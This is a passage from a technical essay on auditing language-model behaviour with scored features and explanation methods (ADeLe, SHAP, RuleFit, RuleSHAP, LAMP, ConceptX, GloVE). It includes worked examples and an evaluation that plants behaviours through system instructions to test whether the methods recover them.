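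The set has 16,108 questions from 63 tasks in 20 benchmarks. GPT-4o rated each question on 18 scales from 0 to 5+. Eleven of the scales measure cognitive demands, such as logical reasoning, and five measure knowledge of different fields. The other two are atypicality, which is how unlikely the question is to have appeared in sources such as textbooks or the internet, and volume, which reflects how long the task would take a person. A nineteenth number, unguessability, is the chance of getting the question wrong by guessing, so a question with four options gets 75%.

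Each scale has a rubric that describes every level and gives three example questions for it, called anchors. For example, one well-known puzzle is to predict where Sally will look for a marble that someone moved while she was away. The puzzle might be level 4 for modelling other minds and level 0 for quantitative reasoning. Zhou and colleagues found that the anchors helped both people and LLMs assign levels.

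Five people also rated a sample of the questions. Their agreement, measured by the index r_WG, averaged 0.83 and ranged from 0.70 to 0.91 across the scales. They then reached a consensus through the Delphi method, in which raters revise their ratings over several rounds after seeing the group's. The agreement between GPT-4o and this consensus averaged 0.86, but the preprint calls this figure r_WG in one passage and a Spearman correlation in another. r_WG compares the spread of the ratings with the spread that random ratings would have, while a Spearman correlation measures only how similarly the two sets of ratings order the questions. If GPT-4o had rated every question exactly one level too high, the Spearman correlation would be 1 but r_WG would be about 0.83.

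Zhou and colleagues trained three predictors for each of 15 LLMs, ranging from Babbage-002 to OpenAI's o1, all now old. The first was a random forest that used the 19 numbers. The second was a random forest that used the average of the GloVe embeddings of the words in the question, where each embedding represents a word as a list of numbers. The third was an 8-billion-parameter Llama model fine-tuned on the text of the questions.

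The predictors were tested on new questions from tasks in the training data, on tasks left out of it, and on entire benchmarks left out of it. The first number in each cell is the AUROC, the chance that the predictor ranks a question the LLM got right above one it got wrong. Guessing gives 0.5. The second number is the calibration error, the average gap between predicted and actual success rates. Both are averages over the 15 LLMs, with more weight on the more accurate ones.

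| Test questions | 19 scores | Embeddings | Fine-tuned Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| New questions, familiar tasks | 0.839 / 0.011 | 0.805 / 0.032 | 0.840 / 0.043 |
| New tasks | 0.810 / 0.022 | 0.740 / 0.047 | 0.788 / 0.075 |
| New benchmarks | 0.747 / 0.037 | 0.480 / 0.114 | 0.692 / 0.121 |

On familiar tasks, the 19 scores ranked questions as well as a model given the full text. The completeness formula, applied to the AUROC with 0.5 as chance, gives almost exactly 1. This is probably the best evidence so far that a short list of readable scores can keep most of the information that matters for some behaviour.

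On new benchmarks, the same calculation gives 1.29. This would be impossible with perfect predictors, because GPT-4o derived the scores from the text, so the text must contain at least as much information. The fine-tuned model had presumably learned clues that worked only on familiar benchmarks. The scores were easier to learn from, which is an advantage but not evidence that they capture everything in the text. An auditor estimating lost information should therefore look mainly at familiar kinds of prompt, where the text predictor is strongest.

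The scores' better calibration isn't evidence that they are complete either. A predictor that gave every question the LLM's average success rate would be almost perfectly calibrated on familiar tasks but have an AUROC of 0.5.

An AUROC of 0.84 also leaves a lot unpredicted. Some of this may be luck, such as correct guesses, but some may depend on question properties that neither predictor captured. The averages also hide differences between models. For GPT-4o, the scores' AUROC fell only from 0.882 on familiar tasks to 0.826 on new benchmarks, but for o1 it fell from 0.853 to 0.710, close to the fine-tuned model's 0.704. Zhou and colleagues attribute the declines mainly to training data that covered too few combinations of demands and included few very hard questions. A missing feature that matters more on some benchmarks than on others would produce the same pattern, and these results can't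 distinguish between the two explanations.

A set of scales can predict success well even if some of them aren't needed. Zhou and colleagues report that six of the scales predicted success almost as well as the full set, perhaps because many of the scales overlap.

Sovrano's scores may be less complete than ADeLe's, because his input scores describe only the topic, while ADeLe scores the whole question. ADeLe also predicts whether an answer is correct, which probably depends on difficulty, but the tone of an answer might depend on a single name in the prompt. A list of features that is complete for one output may be incomplete for another, so an auditor has to repeat the comparison for each output score.

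### What distance correlation shows

Sovrano uses the name correlation certificates for his checks that input and output scores are related. An ordinary correlation can miss a curved relation, so he uses *distance correlation*, which works as follows:

1. For every pair of topics, calculate the distance between their input scores, aᵢⱼ, and the distance between their output scores, bᵢⱼ.
2. Adjust each distance by subtracting the averages of its row and column and adding the overall average. Call the results Aᵢⱼ and Bᵢⱼ.
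3. Average the products AᵢⱼBᵢⱼ. This is large if topics that are unusually far apart on one score tend to be unusually far apart on the other.
4. Divide by √(average of Aᵢⱼ² × average of Bᵢⱼ²) and take the square root.

The distance correlation lies between 0 and 1. Over a whole population, it is 0 only if the two scores are independent. Suppose that topics are split equally among negative (−1), neutral (0) and positive (1), and that the model's subjectivity is 1 for negative and positive topics and 0 for neutral ones. The ordinary correlation is 0, but the distance correlation is 0.56.

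In one of Sovrano's tests, the model was instructed to write several paragraphs about a topic with the highest level of commonality and one sentence about any other topic. The distance correlation between commonality and length ranged from 0.15 for Llama 3.1 8B to 0.87 for GPT-4o mini. In two other tests, which linked positivity to subjectivity, the correlation ranged from 0.73 to 0.90 for the simpler instruction and from 0.49 to 0.83 for the more complex one. All these correlations were significant after a correction for multiple tests.

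These results show association but do not establish completeness. In the advice example, the distance correlation between commonality and length is 0.53, which is medium on Sovrano's scale. With thousands of topics, it would be highly statistically significant. But commonality explains only 20% of the variance, and the certificate does not indicate that a feature is missing.

A low distance correlation doesn't show that the scores are incomplete, either. Commonality alone determined the length instruction, yet the correlation was only 0.15 for one model. That model may have followed the instruction poorly, or very few of its topics may have had the highest level of commonality.

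Sovrano also planned the number of topics only to detect associations. He calculated that 61 topics would give an 80% chance of detecting a correlation of 0.35, and then generated far more. A linear relation of that strength accounts for only 12% of the variance. With more topics, weaker relations become significant, so significance is even less informative about how much the scores leave out.

An association can also come from a feature that isn't in the table, as the association between positivity and polarity does in the crime example. The certificates are still useful for rejecting a rule whose features have no detectable relation to the output. Tests with planted behaviours can check separately whether the certificates predict which rules an explanation method will find.

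Distance correlation could test for missing information if an auditor applied it to different data, namely the surrogate's errors on new topics and embeddings of the prompts. It can compare the two because it works for lists of numbers as well as single numbers. If the correlation is clearly higher than when the errors are shuffled, the prompts contain information that the surrogate didn't use. The auditor would then try a more flexible surrogate, and look for a missing feature if that doesn't help.

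### What the output scores leave out

The ceiling on R² covers only variance in the output score, so it can't measure what the score misses about the response, such as invented statistics. Discarding detail from the output can even make a surrogate look better. Suppose a model writes more when people ask for advice, and its auditor records only whether each response is longer than 300 words. The uncommon cell then contains 0, 0, 1, 1 and the common cell contains 1, 1, 1, 1. The total variance is 0.1875 and the variance between cells is 0.0625, so the ceiling rises from 0.20 to 0.33. But the mutual information between commonality and the output falls from 1 bit to 0.31 bits. Simplifying the output may therefore raise R² only because the surrogate has less to explain.

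Almost any detail of a response could matter to someone, so no single number measures how much the scores preserve. An auditor can instead test for specific differences. One way is to collect two sets of responses that may differ, such as those from the old and new versions of a model, and train two classifiers to tell the sets apart, one using only the output scores and the other using the text.

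Suppose the text classifier is right on 95% of new responses and the score classifier is right on 55%. The two versions clearly differ, but the scores capture little of the difference. It could be trivial, such as a new habit of ending with a question, or serious, such as invented references. The auditor has to read some of the responses that only the text classifier gets right to find out which, and then decide whether to add a score for it.

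When the auditor already has a specific concern, such as dangerous errors, people can label a sample of responses for it. If the output scores predict those labels no better than chance, no explanation of the scores can support a conclusion about dangerous errors, however accurate the surrogate is.

### When a score carries more than its name

Leakage can also be subtler than a feature that performs the whole task, because a score can contain information that its name doesn't suggest. Feng and colleagues give the example of a bird with no gray on its breast. A person asked whether the bird has a gray breast would record 0, but a system that gives continuous scores might record 0.2 because the bird has a blue breast or a gray head. A predictor can use that 0.2 as a clue to the species, while a reader of the explanation will think the clue was a gray breast. The risk is greatest when developers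 train the scorer and the predictor together, because the scorer can then learn to pass on whatever information helps the predictor.

Leakage can hide a missing feature. Suppose that commonality is 0.20 for uncommon topics and 0.80 for common ones, but that the scorer adds 0.01 whenever the prompt asks for advice. The lengths in the example are then as follows:

| Commonality score | Length (hundreds of words) |
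|---|---|
| 0.20 | 2 |
| 0.21 | 6 |
| 0.80 | 4 |
| 0.81 | 8 |

A decision tree can separate these four values and predict every length, so the ceiling rises from 0.20 to 1. The comparison with the full text would then show nothing missing. But commonality would appear to explain all of the variation, when it explains only a fifth. Rounding the scores to one decimal place brings the ceiling back to 0.20.

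Small differences in expected ratings are hard to interpret. A rating of 3.90 instead of 3.85 might reflect slightly more controversy, or something else about the text that made the LLM less certain. To check, an auditor can fit the explanation twice, once with expected ratings and once with whole-number ratings. If the predictions are much worse with whole numbers, the decimals contain useful information, and it is worth finding out what it is before crediting the named feature.

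Sovrano's input scores are whole-number ratings, which leave less room for leakage but don't rule it out. For example, a model that has learned to hedge about certain topics might rate them as controversial because it hedges about them. The controversy ratings would then predict hedging very well without explaining it.

Leakage might account for some of ADeLe's success, since GPT-4o could have given higher levels to questions that were hard for it in ways the rubrics don't cover. GPT-4o was the easiest LLM to predict from the scores. But on familiar tasks, it was also the easiest to predict from the embeddings and from the fine-tuned model, neither of which used its ratings. So its rating of the questions is probably not the main reason it was so predictable.

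Scoring the same feature with another LLM is a partial check. If the explanation works only with the original scorer, that scorer may be adding information of its own. But when the score is supposed to capture the audited model's beliefs, another model's scores may differ because its beliefs differ. For a more direct check, the auditor can edit the text in a way that shouldn't affect the feature. For example, the auditor can change "Explain insulin" to "What should I do about insulin?" and score both versions for commonality. If the edited version scores consistently higher across many such pairs, the score is measuring more than commonality.

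## Running explanation methods on the scores

Once the auditor has a table of scores with one row per topic, they can use an explanation method to find patterns in it. Sovrano tested two established methods, SHAP and RuleFit, and a combination of them that he calls RuleSHAP. SHAP is an attribution method, while RuleFit and RuleSHAP extract rules.

### Shapley values

SHAP uses Shapley values, which come from game theory and divide a payment among players who earned it together. Suppose that a model's output score depends on two properties of a topic:

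| | Not positive | Positive |
|---|---|---|
| Not common | 2 | 2 |
| Common | 4 | 10 |

A topic that is both common and positive scores 10, which is 8 more than a topic that is neither. To divide the 8 points between the two properties, we add them one at a time, in both orders, and average what each one adds to the score.

| Order | Added by commonality | Added by positivity |
|---|---|---|
| Commonality first | 4 − 2 = 2 | 10 − 4 = 6 |
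| Positivity first | 10 − 2 = 8 | 2 − 2 = 0 |
| Average | 5 | 3 |

The credits of 5 and 3 correctly add up to 8, but they don't show that most of the effect requires both properties. If commonality always added 5 and positivity always added 3, the four outputs would be 2, 7, 5 and 10, and the credits would be the same. Someone who saw only the credits might expect an output of 5 for a positive but uncommon topic, but the model in the table gives 2.

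Eleven features can be ordered in 39,916,800 ways, so Sovrano uses a version of SHAP that samples some of the orders. To remove a feature, SHAP replaces its score with a background value. Sovrano sets this value slightly below the lowest score in the table, so a feature's credit measures the effect of the topic's actual score relative to having almost none of the property.

### Turning trees into rules

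RuleFit can state a joint condition directly. It works in four steps:

1. Fit a small decision tree that predicts the output score from the input scores. Fit another tree to the errors that remain, and repeat. This is called gradient boosting.
2. Turn each path through a tree into a rule. If a tree splits on commonality and then on positivity, one of its paths is "commonality > 0.5 and positivity > 0.5".
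3. Make a new table X with a column for each rule. An entry is 1 if the topic meets the rule's conditions and 0 if it doesn't.
4. Predict the output from these columns with LASSO, a form of linear regression that sets many coefficients to exactly 0.

LASSO chooses the coefficients w that minimize

½ Σ(v − Xw)² + α Σ|wⱼ|

The first term measures the prediction errors, and the second adds a penalty for each coefficient in proportion to its size. A rule stays in the model only if it reduces the errors enough to offset its penalty. Raising α removes more rules.

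For the two-property example, the ideal result would be

output = 2 + 2 × [common] + 6 × [common and positive]

where each bracket is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise. This formula gives all four outputs and shows that positivity matters only for common topics.

RuleFit ranks the surviving rules by |w| × √(s(1 − s)), where s is the share of topics that meet the rule's conditions. A rule that adds 500 characters to 2% of responses ranks below one that adds 200 characters to half of them, because the first scores 500 × √(0.02 × 0.98) = 70 and the second scores 200 × √(0.5 × 0.5) = 100.

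### RuleSHAP

Sovrano found that ordinary boosting can rank joint conditions too low. RuleSHAP is meant to fix this by using Shapley values to direct RuleFit towards the features that matter most overall.

**Weighting the features.** SHAP gives each feature a credit ρ for every topic. RuleSHAP combines the sizes of these credits into a single number for each feature:

raw weight = average of |ρ| + standard deviation of |ρ|

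It then divides the raw weights by their total, so that they add up to 1. Including the standard deviation gives more weight to features that matter a lot for a few topics. If a feature has a credit of 10 for a tenth of the topics and 0 for the rest, its average is 1 and its standard deviation is 3, so its raw weight is 4. A feature with a credit of 2 for every topic has a raw weight of 2. Sovrano chose this sum because it ranked the relevant features higher in his tests than the average or the maximum did.

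**Growing the trees.** RuleSHAP fits 300 trees with up to five levels of splits. At each level it draws about one feature at random, and a feature with twice the weight is twice as likely to be drawn. If the relevant features have a combined weight of q, the chance that at least one of them appears on a path with L splits is

1 − (1 − q)ᴸ

With two relevant features out of eleven and five splits on a path, the chance that the path includes at least one relevant feature is 63% if all features have equal weight, and 97% if the two have a combined weight of 0.5. A joint condition needs both features on the same path. If the 0.5 is divided equally between them, the chance of this rises from 12% to 56%, though a useful path also needs the right thresholds.

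**Selecting the rules.** RuleSHAP changes the LASSO charge so that rules about unimportant features cost more:

½ Σ(v − Xw)² + α Σ |wⱼ| / (rⱼ + ε)

Here rⱼ is the average weight of the features in rule j, and ε is a small number that prevents division by zero. Suppose commonality has a weight of 0.30, positivity 0.20 and interdisciplinarity 0.04. A rule about commonality and positivity has an average weight of 0.25, so its penalty is about 4α per unit of coefficient. Adding a condition about interdisciplinarity lowers the average to 0.18 and raises the penalty to about 5.6α. This discourages irrelevant extra conditions. But the penalty for a rule about commonality alone is only about 3.3α, so the formula also slightly favours that rule over the correct joint rule.

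**Ranking the rules.** RuleSHAP ranks rules only by the size of their coefficients, |w|, and not by how many topics they cover, because a real behaviour may affect only a few topics. But a rule that covers few topics could get a large coefficient by chance, so it helps to show the number of topics beside each rule.

Sovrano gives short mathematical arguments for the two steps that use the weights. Both assume that the weights are higher for the relevant features. If the weights are misleading, RuleSHAP will draw the wrong features more often and then apply a smaller penalty to rules that contain them.

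### When no prompt has the required scores

SHAP requires the output that would result if some of a topic's scores changed. Since no prompt corresponds to the changed scores, Sovrano uses the output scores of the closest topic in the table.

This works well if there is a close match, but it can give badly wrong credits if there isn't. Suppose that the model follows the two-property example, with any score above 0.5 counting as common or positive, and that the auditor has only four topics:

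| Topic | Commonality | Positivity | Output |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1.0 | 1.0 | 10 |
| B | 0.6 | 1.0 | 10 |
| C | 1.0 | 0.2 | 4 |
| D | 0.2 | 0.2 | 2 |

To explain topic A, SHAP needs the output for a topic with a commonality of 0.2 and a positivity of 1.0. The model would give 2, but the table has no such topic. The closest is B, at a distance of 0.4, so SHAP uses B's output, 10. Commonality then gets a credit of 1 instead of 5, and positivity gets 7 instead of 3. The credits still add up to 8, so checking the total wouldn't reveal the mistake.

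Sovrano also tries to find topics that match the background values of the removed features. In this table, that would mean using D, which has the lowest commonality. Its output of 2 is correct only by luck, because D isn't positive.

Gaps like this are likely because SHAP evaluates unusual combinations of feature values. Removing the three valence features together, for example, requires a topic that is barely positive, barely negative and barely neutral, and few such topics exist. The closest one will probably score high on at least one of the three, so SHAP will remove only part of the valence and may underestimate its effect.

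The closest topic can also differ on several features at once. A topic that differs by one level on three features is √(3 × 0.2²) ≈ 0.35 away, which is closer than one that differs by two levels on a single feature (0.4). If one of the three features controls the behaviour, the more distant topic would be the better substitute. These distances also treat every step between levels as equal, which ordinal scores don't guarantee.

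Sovrano checked the substitution on 24,576 changed rows. In about 23% of them, two or more topics were equally close, and the method picked one. He compared its output with the average of the tied topics. The average difference was between 0.012 and 0.030 for subjectivity, which runs from 0 to 1, and between 0.035 and 0.044 for polarity, which runs from −1 to 1. If these averages include the rows without ties, where the difference is always 0, the average difference among tied rows was roughly four times as large.

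This is reassuring about ties, but it doesn't measure how far the closest topic is from the required scores. In the example above, B is the only closest topic, so its difference would be 0 even though its output is wrong by 8. Sovrano also doesn't report these differences for length, which has no upper limit.

He claims no formal bound on the error, and a useful bound would be hard to get. The usual approach is to assume that the output changes by at most K for each unit of distance, which limits the error to K times the distance to the substitute. But a behaviour with a threshold can switch on between two neighbouring levels, which are 0.2 apart. If subjectivity can jump from 0 to 1 over that distance, K is at least 5, and the bound for a substitute one level away is at least 1, the whole range of the score.

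An auditor can still test whether sparse regions affect the results. They can record the distance to every substitute, recalculate the feature weights using only the close ones, and see whether the ranking changes. They can also leave out each real topic in turn and check how well the closest remaining topic predicts its output. This second test can overstate how well substitutes work, because real topics tend to have more neighbours than the unusual score combinations SHAP evaluates. Where there is a gap, the auditor can ask an LLM to suggest topics with the missing scores, although some combinations may have no matching topic.

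The substitution does less damage in RuleSHAP than when SHAP's credits are the final explanation. RuleSHAP uses the credits only to set priorities and fits the trees and coefficients to real topics. Bad credits can make it miss a good rule or keep a weak one, but they don't change the outputs the rules must predict.

### Reading a rule

A decision tree can split the topics only between scores that occur in the table, and it usually puts the threshold halfway. For ratings of 2 and 3, stored as 0.4 and 0.6, the threshold is 0.5. Any other threshold between those two scores would split the topics the same way, so the exact number has no meaning of its own. One rule for Llama 3.1 8B requires a negativity above 0.89, which selects only the topics rated 5, as a threshold of 0.9 would.

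These are four of the six highest-ranked rules that RuleSHAP found for the length of GPT-4o's responses in one of the tests with planted instructions:

| Commonality rating | Positivity rating | Interdisciplinarity rating | Coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 3 to 5 | Any | +2,005.67 |
| 2 | 3 to 5 | 3 | +110.85 |
| 1 or 2 | 3 to 5 | 3 to 5 | +100.95 |
| 3 to 5 | Any | 1 or 2 | −55.70 |

The top rule adds about 2,000 characters to the predicted length. When several rules apply to a topic, their coefficients are summed. For example, a topic with ratings of 2, 4 and 3 meets the conditions of the first three rules, which together add about 2,217 characters. The second and third rules are therefore small adjustments to the first, and reading either alone would be misleading.

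In Sovrano's paraphrase of the top rule, the model writes a longer explanation if a topic is relatively uncommon and has a high positivity score. This is easy to understand, but a positivity of 3 out of 5 is only the middle of the scale. The ratings are also GPT-4o's own estimates of how people write about the topic online. It would be more careful to say that when GPT-4o rates a topic 1 or 2 for commonality and at least 3 for positivity, its explanation tends to be about 2,000 characters longer.

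Missing rating levels can make a rule ambiguous. If the topics that reach a split have ratings of 2 and 4 but never 3, the threshold will be about 0.6, the score for a 3. The rule will put a 3 on one side of the split, but the data contain no evidence about which side it belongs on. Listing how many topics have each rating would warn the reader about such gaps.

The ranking matters because few people would read past the first ten or twenty rules, and RuleSHAP kept between 943 and 2,316 for each model over all the planted tests and output scores.

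### Methods that query the model again

Other methods avoid substitute topics by generating a new model output after each change. They differ in what they change, so their explanations describe different things.

*Changing the model's stated reasons.* Chen, Ko and colleagues (2026), in *LAMP*, start by asking an LLM to classify a text, give a probability and list the factors behind its decision, with a weight for each. They repeat this several times and have the LLM merge the answers into five factors. For a film review, these might include the quality of the jokes and the acting. The method then works like this:

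1. Multiply each weight by a random number close to 1.
2. Give the LLM the same text and factors with the new weights, and ask for a new probability.
3. Repeat this many times, then fit a linear model that predicts the probability from the weights.

The size of the random changes involves a compromise. Large changes take the linear model into regions where the true relation may be curved, but small ones are hard to distinguish from noise. Chen and colleagues estimate the best size as

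δ = (9dσ² / (n‖H‖²))^(1/(4 + d))

where d is the number of factors, n is the number of queries, σ² is the noise and ‖H‖ measures the curvature. More curvature calls for smaller changes, and more noise calls for larger ones.

LAMP can try any combination of weights because it writes them into the prompt. But this tests how the model responds when someone tells it what to consider important, which may not be how it reached its original answer. Even with these instructions, the weights explained only part of the variation. Among the four older LLMs that Chen and colleagues tested, the average R² ranged from 0.16 for Claude 3.5 Haiku on hate speech to 0.42 for GPT-4.1-mini on film reviews. They attribute these modest values partly to cases where the model is nearly certain, so its probability barely changes.

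Chen and colleagues also tested the linear models on rewritten texts. In one review, for example, "thoroughly uninteresting" became "somewhat engaging". The LLM gave a new probability and new weights, and the linear model had to predict the probability from the weights. Its predictions were generally better than always guessing 0.5 or the average. This is good evidence that the LLM's weights and probabilities are consistent with each other. It's weaker evidence that the weights describe what caused the decision, because the LLM reports both. Chen and colleagues don't claim that the weights describe the cause.

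LAMP is also local, since each text has its own factors and linear model. For a global explanation, an auditor would have to use the same factors for every text, and so would again have to choose a list of features.

*Changing words in the prompt.* ConceptX, the method from Amara and colleagues that replaces content words, calculates Shapley values for the words. It samples combinations of words to keep, replaces or deletes the others, and sends each edited prompt to the model. It then scores the response by its similarity to a target text, using

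v = cos(embedding of the response, embedding of the target)

The cosine is 1 when the two embeddings point in the same direction. The target can be the original response, in which case the method measures what keeps the response the same. It can also be a word such as "harmful" or "woman", and the similarity is then the output's score on that feature. Unlike RuleSHAP, ConceptX scores only the output and leaves the input as text.

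Amara and colleagues tested this on 240 prompts that each ended with "You are a woman" or "You are a man" and were likely to produce stereotyped answers. ConceptX ranked the gender word first or second in more than half of the cases for all three models. TokenSHAP, which uses every token and compares responses with the original one, did so in fewer than 10%. The gender word came first almost twice as often when the target was the gender instead of the original response. However, naming a target did not help in their tests on sentiment and harmful requests.

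ConceptX can miss words like "not" because it considers only content words. In the sentiment test with Gemma 3 4B, deleting TokenSHAP's top word changed the predicted sentiment by 0.333, compared with 0.297 for the best version of ConceptX. Amara and colleagues think this model relies more on words such as "not" and "without". The computation required also limits ConceptX on long prompts, as it does token-level methods. ConceptX explains one prompt at a time, and Amara and colleagues leave global explanations to future work.

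*Merging local reasons into global rules.* GloVE, from Gajcin, Miehling and colleagues (2025), in *Interpreting LLM-as-a-Judge Policies via Verifiable Global Explanations*, does produce global rules from text. (It has no connection to the GloVe word embeddings.) It explains LLM judges that sort texts into categories, such as harmful and harmless. One judge wrongly called this question harmful: "How do I cut off the heads of some fish I am cooking?" GloVE explains such a verdict in three steps:

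1. A separate LLM proposes concepts that support each possible verdict, such as "distressing imagery" for harmful and "culinary context" for harmless.
2. LIME, a method that changes words and fits a linear model to the results, finds the words that influenced the judge. Here they are "cut off" for harmful, and "fish" and "cooking" for harmless.
3. Another LLM checks whether these words support each concept and discards the concepts they don't support.

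The result is an explanation such as "harmful because of distressing imagery, despite the culinary context". GloVE then groups similar concepts from many texts, has an LLM propose a name for each group, and merges the concepts that a separate program classifies as implying that name. The final rules keep the "despite" part, which can help an auditor see where a judge's criteria are too broad.

Merging can lose a lot of information. When Gajcin and colleagues skipped the check on the shared names, the rules' agreement with one judge, Granite Guardian, fell from 0.99 to 0 on one set of prompts and from 0.88 to 0.05 on another. Agreement rose on a third set, so the check doesn't always help.

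With the check, the rules agreed with Granite Guardian on 71% to 98% of prompts across seven datasets, and with Llama Guard on 57% to 97%. The highest figures are less impressive because datasets such as HarmBench and SimpleSafetyTests consist of harmful requests, so a rule that called everything harmful could do very well on them. XSTest is more demanding because it includes harmless questions that sound dangerous. Agreement there was 74% with Granite Guardian and 60% with Llama Guard.

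The rules were also hard to use. In a study with 18 people, those who saw GloVE's rules predicted the judge's verdicts correctly 60% of the time, and those who saw rules based on single words did so 58% of the time. The difference wasn't statistically significant, so naming features in plain language evidently isn't enough to make an explanation useful.

GloVE checks only that influential words support a concept, and never changes the concept to see whether the verdict changes. The same words might support several concepts. For example, "cut off" could support "violence", "distressing imagery" or "use of knives", and the judge might respond to only one of these. RuleSHAP has a similar weakness when features overlap, but its graded scores can at least show whether a stronger version of a property has a larger effect, while GloVE records only whether a concept is present.

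### What the impossibility theorems rule out

Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022), in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, proved that a large class of attribution methods can be no better than guessing at some common tasks. SHAP belongs to this class because it has two properties:

- It is *complete*: the credits add up to the difference between the model's output and its average output over the background values.
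- It is *linear*: if the model simply adds up separate effects of the features, each feature gets the credit it would get alone.

Suppose that someone wants to know whether raising one feature slightly would raise or lower the output for a particular input, and decides using only SHAP's credits. The main theorem states that

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

Here sensitivity is a test's lowest chance of recognizing a model whose output falls, across all such models, and specificity is the same for models whose output rises. If a test's sensitivity is at least 90%, its specificity is at most 10%. Someone who ignored the model and answered "falling" 90% of the time would do equally well.

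SHAP compares the input with background values that may be far from it. Changing how a model behaves far from the input can therefore give an input feature almost any SHAP credit, even if the model's behavior near the input stays the same.

Sovrano's planted behaviour of writing convoluted prose at interdisciplinarity levels 1, 3 and 5 shows how this can happen with scores. Suppose convoluted prose has a Gunning–Fog index of 18 and plain prose 12, and removing the feature means using a topic at level 1. For a topic at level 3, interdisciplinarity gets a credit of 18 − 18 = 0, the same as it would get if the model ignored interdisciplinarity. Yet moving the topic one level up or down would lower the index by 6.

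Looking at many topics helps here. Topics at levels 2 and 4 get a credit of −6, so if all five levels are equally common, the average absolute credit is 2.4, and RuleSHAP gives the feature a positive weight. The theorem applies to the credits for a single input, so the credits for a whole table may still be informative. But it doesn't guarantee that they are reliable, and taking their absolute values discards the direction of each effect.

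The theorem has other limits:

- **It describes the worst case.** It shows that some models will fool the method, not that most will. Bilodeau and colleagues do have evidence that failures are common, though. For a family of simple formulas, the sign of the credit was wrong at least a quarter of the time. In experiments with neural networks, SHAP was close to random guessing.
- **It assumes continuous inputs.** Bilodeau and colleagues expect the same result for discrete inputs with more than a few values, but it isn't clear whether five levels are enough.
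- **It requires a flexible class of models.** If the auditor knew that the output was a simple weighted sum of the scores, SHAP would identify the effects correctly. There is little reason to expect that of an LLM.
- **It doesn't cover rules.** A rule from RuleFit or RuleSHAP isn't a complete and linear attribution, and an auditor can test it directly on new topics.

The theorem therefore gives an auditor good reason not to read a single topic's credit as a prediction of what would happen if that topic's score changed. The auditor can still reasonably use SHAP to suggest which features to examine, as long as they test the suggestions another way.

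Bilodeau and colleagues recommend a simpler approach for questions about changes, which is to change the feature, run the model, and repeat. The auditor can't do this in a table of scores, because finding the closest topic only looks up an old response. Running SHAP on more of these lookups adds no new evidence about the model. To follow the recommendation, the auditor has to go back to text and write new prompts that differ in the property of interest.

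## Testing the procedure on planted behaviours

An auditor who extracts a rule from an ordinary model usually has no known answer to check it against. One solution is to plant a known behaviour in a model, run the procedure, and check whether it recovers the matching rule. Sovrano did this with GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-4o mini, GPT-4o and the 8B and 70B versions of Llama 3.1. All five models are old, so the results are more informative about explanation methods than about current LLMs.

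### Fourteen planted rules

Sovrano planted the behaviours with system instructions, which tell a model how to respond before it reads the user's prompt. A small program looked up each topic's stored ratings and chose the instructions accordingly. He wrote three templates:

| Template | Trigger | Instruction | Output scores that should change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Univariate | Commonality 5 | At least three long paragraphs (one short sentence for all other topics) | Length, overload, oversimplification |
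| Conjunctive | Commonality 1 or 2, and positivity 3 to 5 | Several paragraphs | Length, subjectivity, all three LLM ratings |
| | Positivity 4 or 5 | Subjective language that stresses negative or controversial aspects | |
| Non-convex | The conjunctive triggers, plus interdisciplinarity 1, 3 or 5 | The same, plus convoluted prose | The same five, plus the Gunning–Fog index |

The last trigger is called "non-convex" because it has gaps, switching on and off as interdisciplinarity rises. Each output score that should change counts as one pair with its trigger. The templates have 3, 5 and 6 pairs, or 14 in all.

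Suppose GPT-4o has rated a topic 2 for commonality and 4 for positivity. Under the conjunctive template, the test works like this:

1. The program finds that the ratings meet both conditions and sends both instructions.
2. GPT-4o receives the request to explain the topic and writes several paragraphs in a sceptical, frustrated tone.
3. The scorers turn the response into seven output scores.
4. When every topic has a row in the table, the explanation method searches the table for rules. It never sees the instructions.

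For length, the correct rule is "commonality is at most 2 and positivity is at least 3". For subjectivity, it is "positivity is at least 4", which has only one condition although it belongs to the conjunctive template. The non-convex template uses the same triggers for length and subjectivity as the conjunctive one, and only its trigger for the instruction about convoluted prose has gaps. Because the template names don't describe every rule in them, results for each template don't cleanly measure how hard each kind of rule is.

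### How often the methods found the rules

A method scores 1 on a pair if it ranks the correct rule first, 1/2 if second, and so on. The average of these scores is the mean reciprocal rank, or MRR. MRR@1 is the share of pairs for which the method ranks the correct rule first. With five models and 14 pairs, each method was tested 70 times. The counts below are calculated from the rates Sovrano reports for each model.

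| Method | Univariate (of 15) | Conjunctive (of 25) | Non-convex (of 30) | All (of 70) | MRR@1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| RuleFit | 6 | 8 | 8 | 22 | 0.314 |
| RuleSHAP | 10 | 18 | 12 | 40 | 0.571 |

RuleSHAP found the most rules, with the largest gain on the conjunctive template. Sovrano reports a p-value of 0.003 for RuleSHAP ranking first more often than RuleFit. The evidence is somewhat weaker than this p-value suggests, because the 70 results aren't independent. They come from three templates, two of which share instructions, and every pair for a model uses the same topics.

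Looking further down the lists helped only a little. RuleSHAP's average MRR rose to 0.62 when the first ten rules counted, which works out at roughly 50 correct rules out of 70. In the other 20 or so cases, the planted rule was not among the first ten.

Sovrano attributes the zero for decision trees to overfitting. Each rule in a tree is a complete path from the first split to a final group of topics. These trees had between 648 and 1,058 rules, so most rules probably had many conditions. A tree could split on the right features early and predict the responses well, yet never contain a rule with only two conditions.

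Using feature weights to grow the trees helped RuleSHAP more than using them to select the rules. It found 33 rules without the weighted penalty in the selection step, but 13 without the weighted trees, no more than a version of RuleFit that used the same boosting software and no weights.

The number of rules RuleSHAP found also varied a lot between models, from 5 of 14 for GPT-3.5 Turbo to 11 of 14 for GPT-4o. Sovrano suggests that the exact thresholds were hard to find for GPT-3.5 Turbo because its table had less than half as many topics as GPT-4o's. But RuleSHAP found four of GPT-3.5 Turbo's six rules for length, subjectivity and the Gunning–Fog index, and only one of its eight rules for the LLM ratings of responses. A small table should affect both groups, so GPT-3.5 Turbo may also have rated the responses poorly.

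### Exact matches and near misses

MRR gives no credit for a rule that is almost right. A more forgiving measure is the *Matthews correlation coefficient* (MCC), which compares the topics that meet a rule's conditions with those that actually triggered the behaviour:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √((TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN))

TP is the number of topics that both the rule and the trigger select, and TN is the number that neither selects. FP is the number that only the rule selects, and FN is the number that only the trigger selects. An MCC of 1 means the rule and the trigger always agree, and 0 means they agree no more than they would by chance.

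The conjunctive trigger for length shows how far the two measures can differ if we assume that all ratings are equally common and independent.

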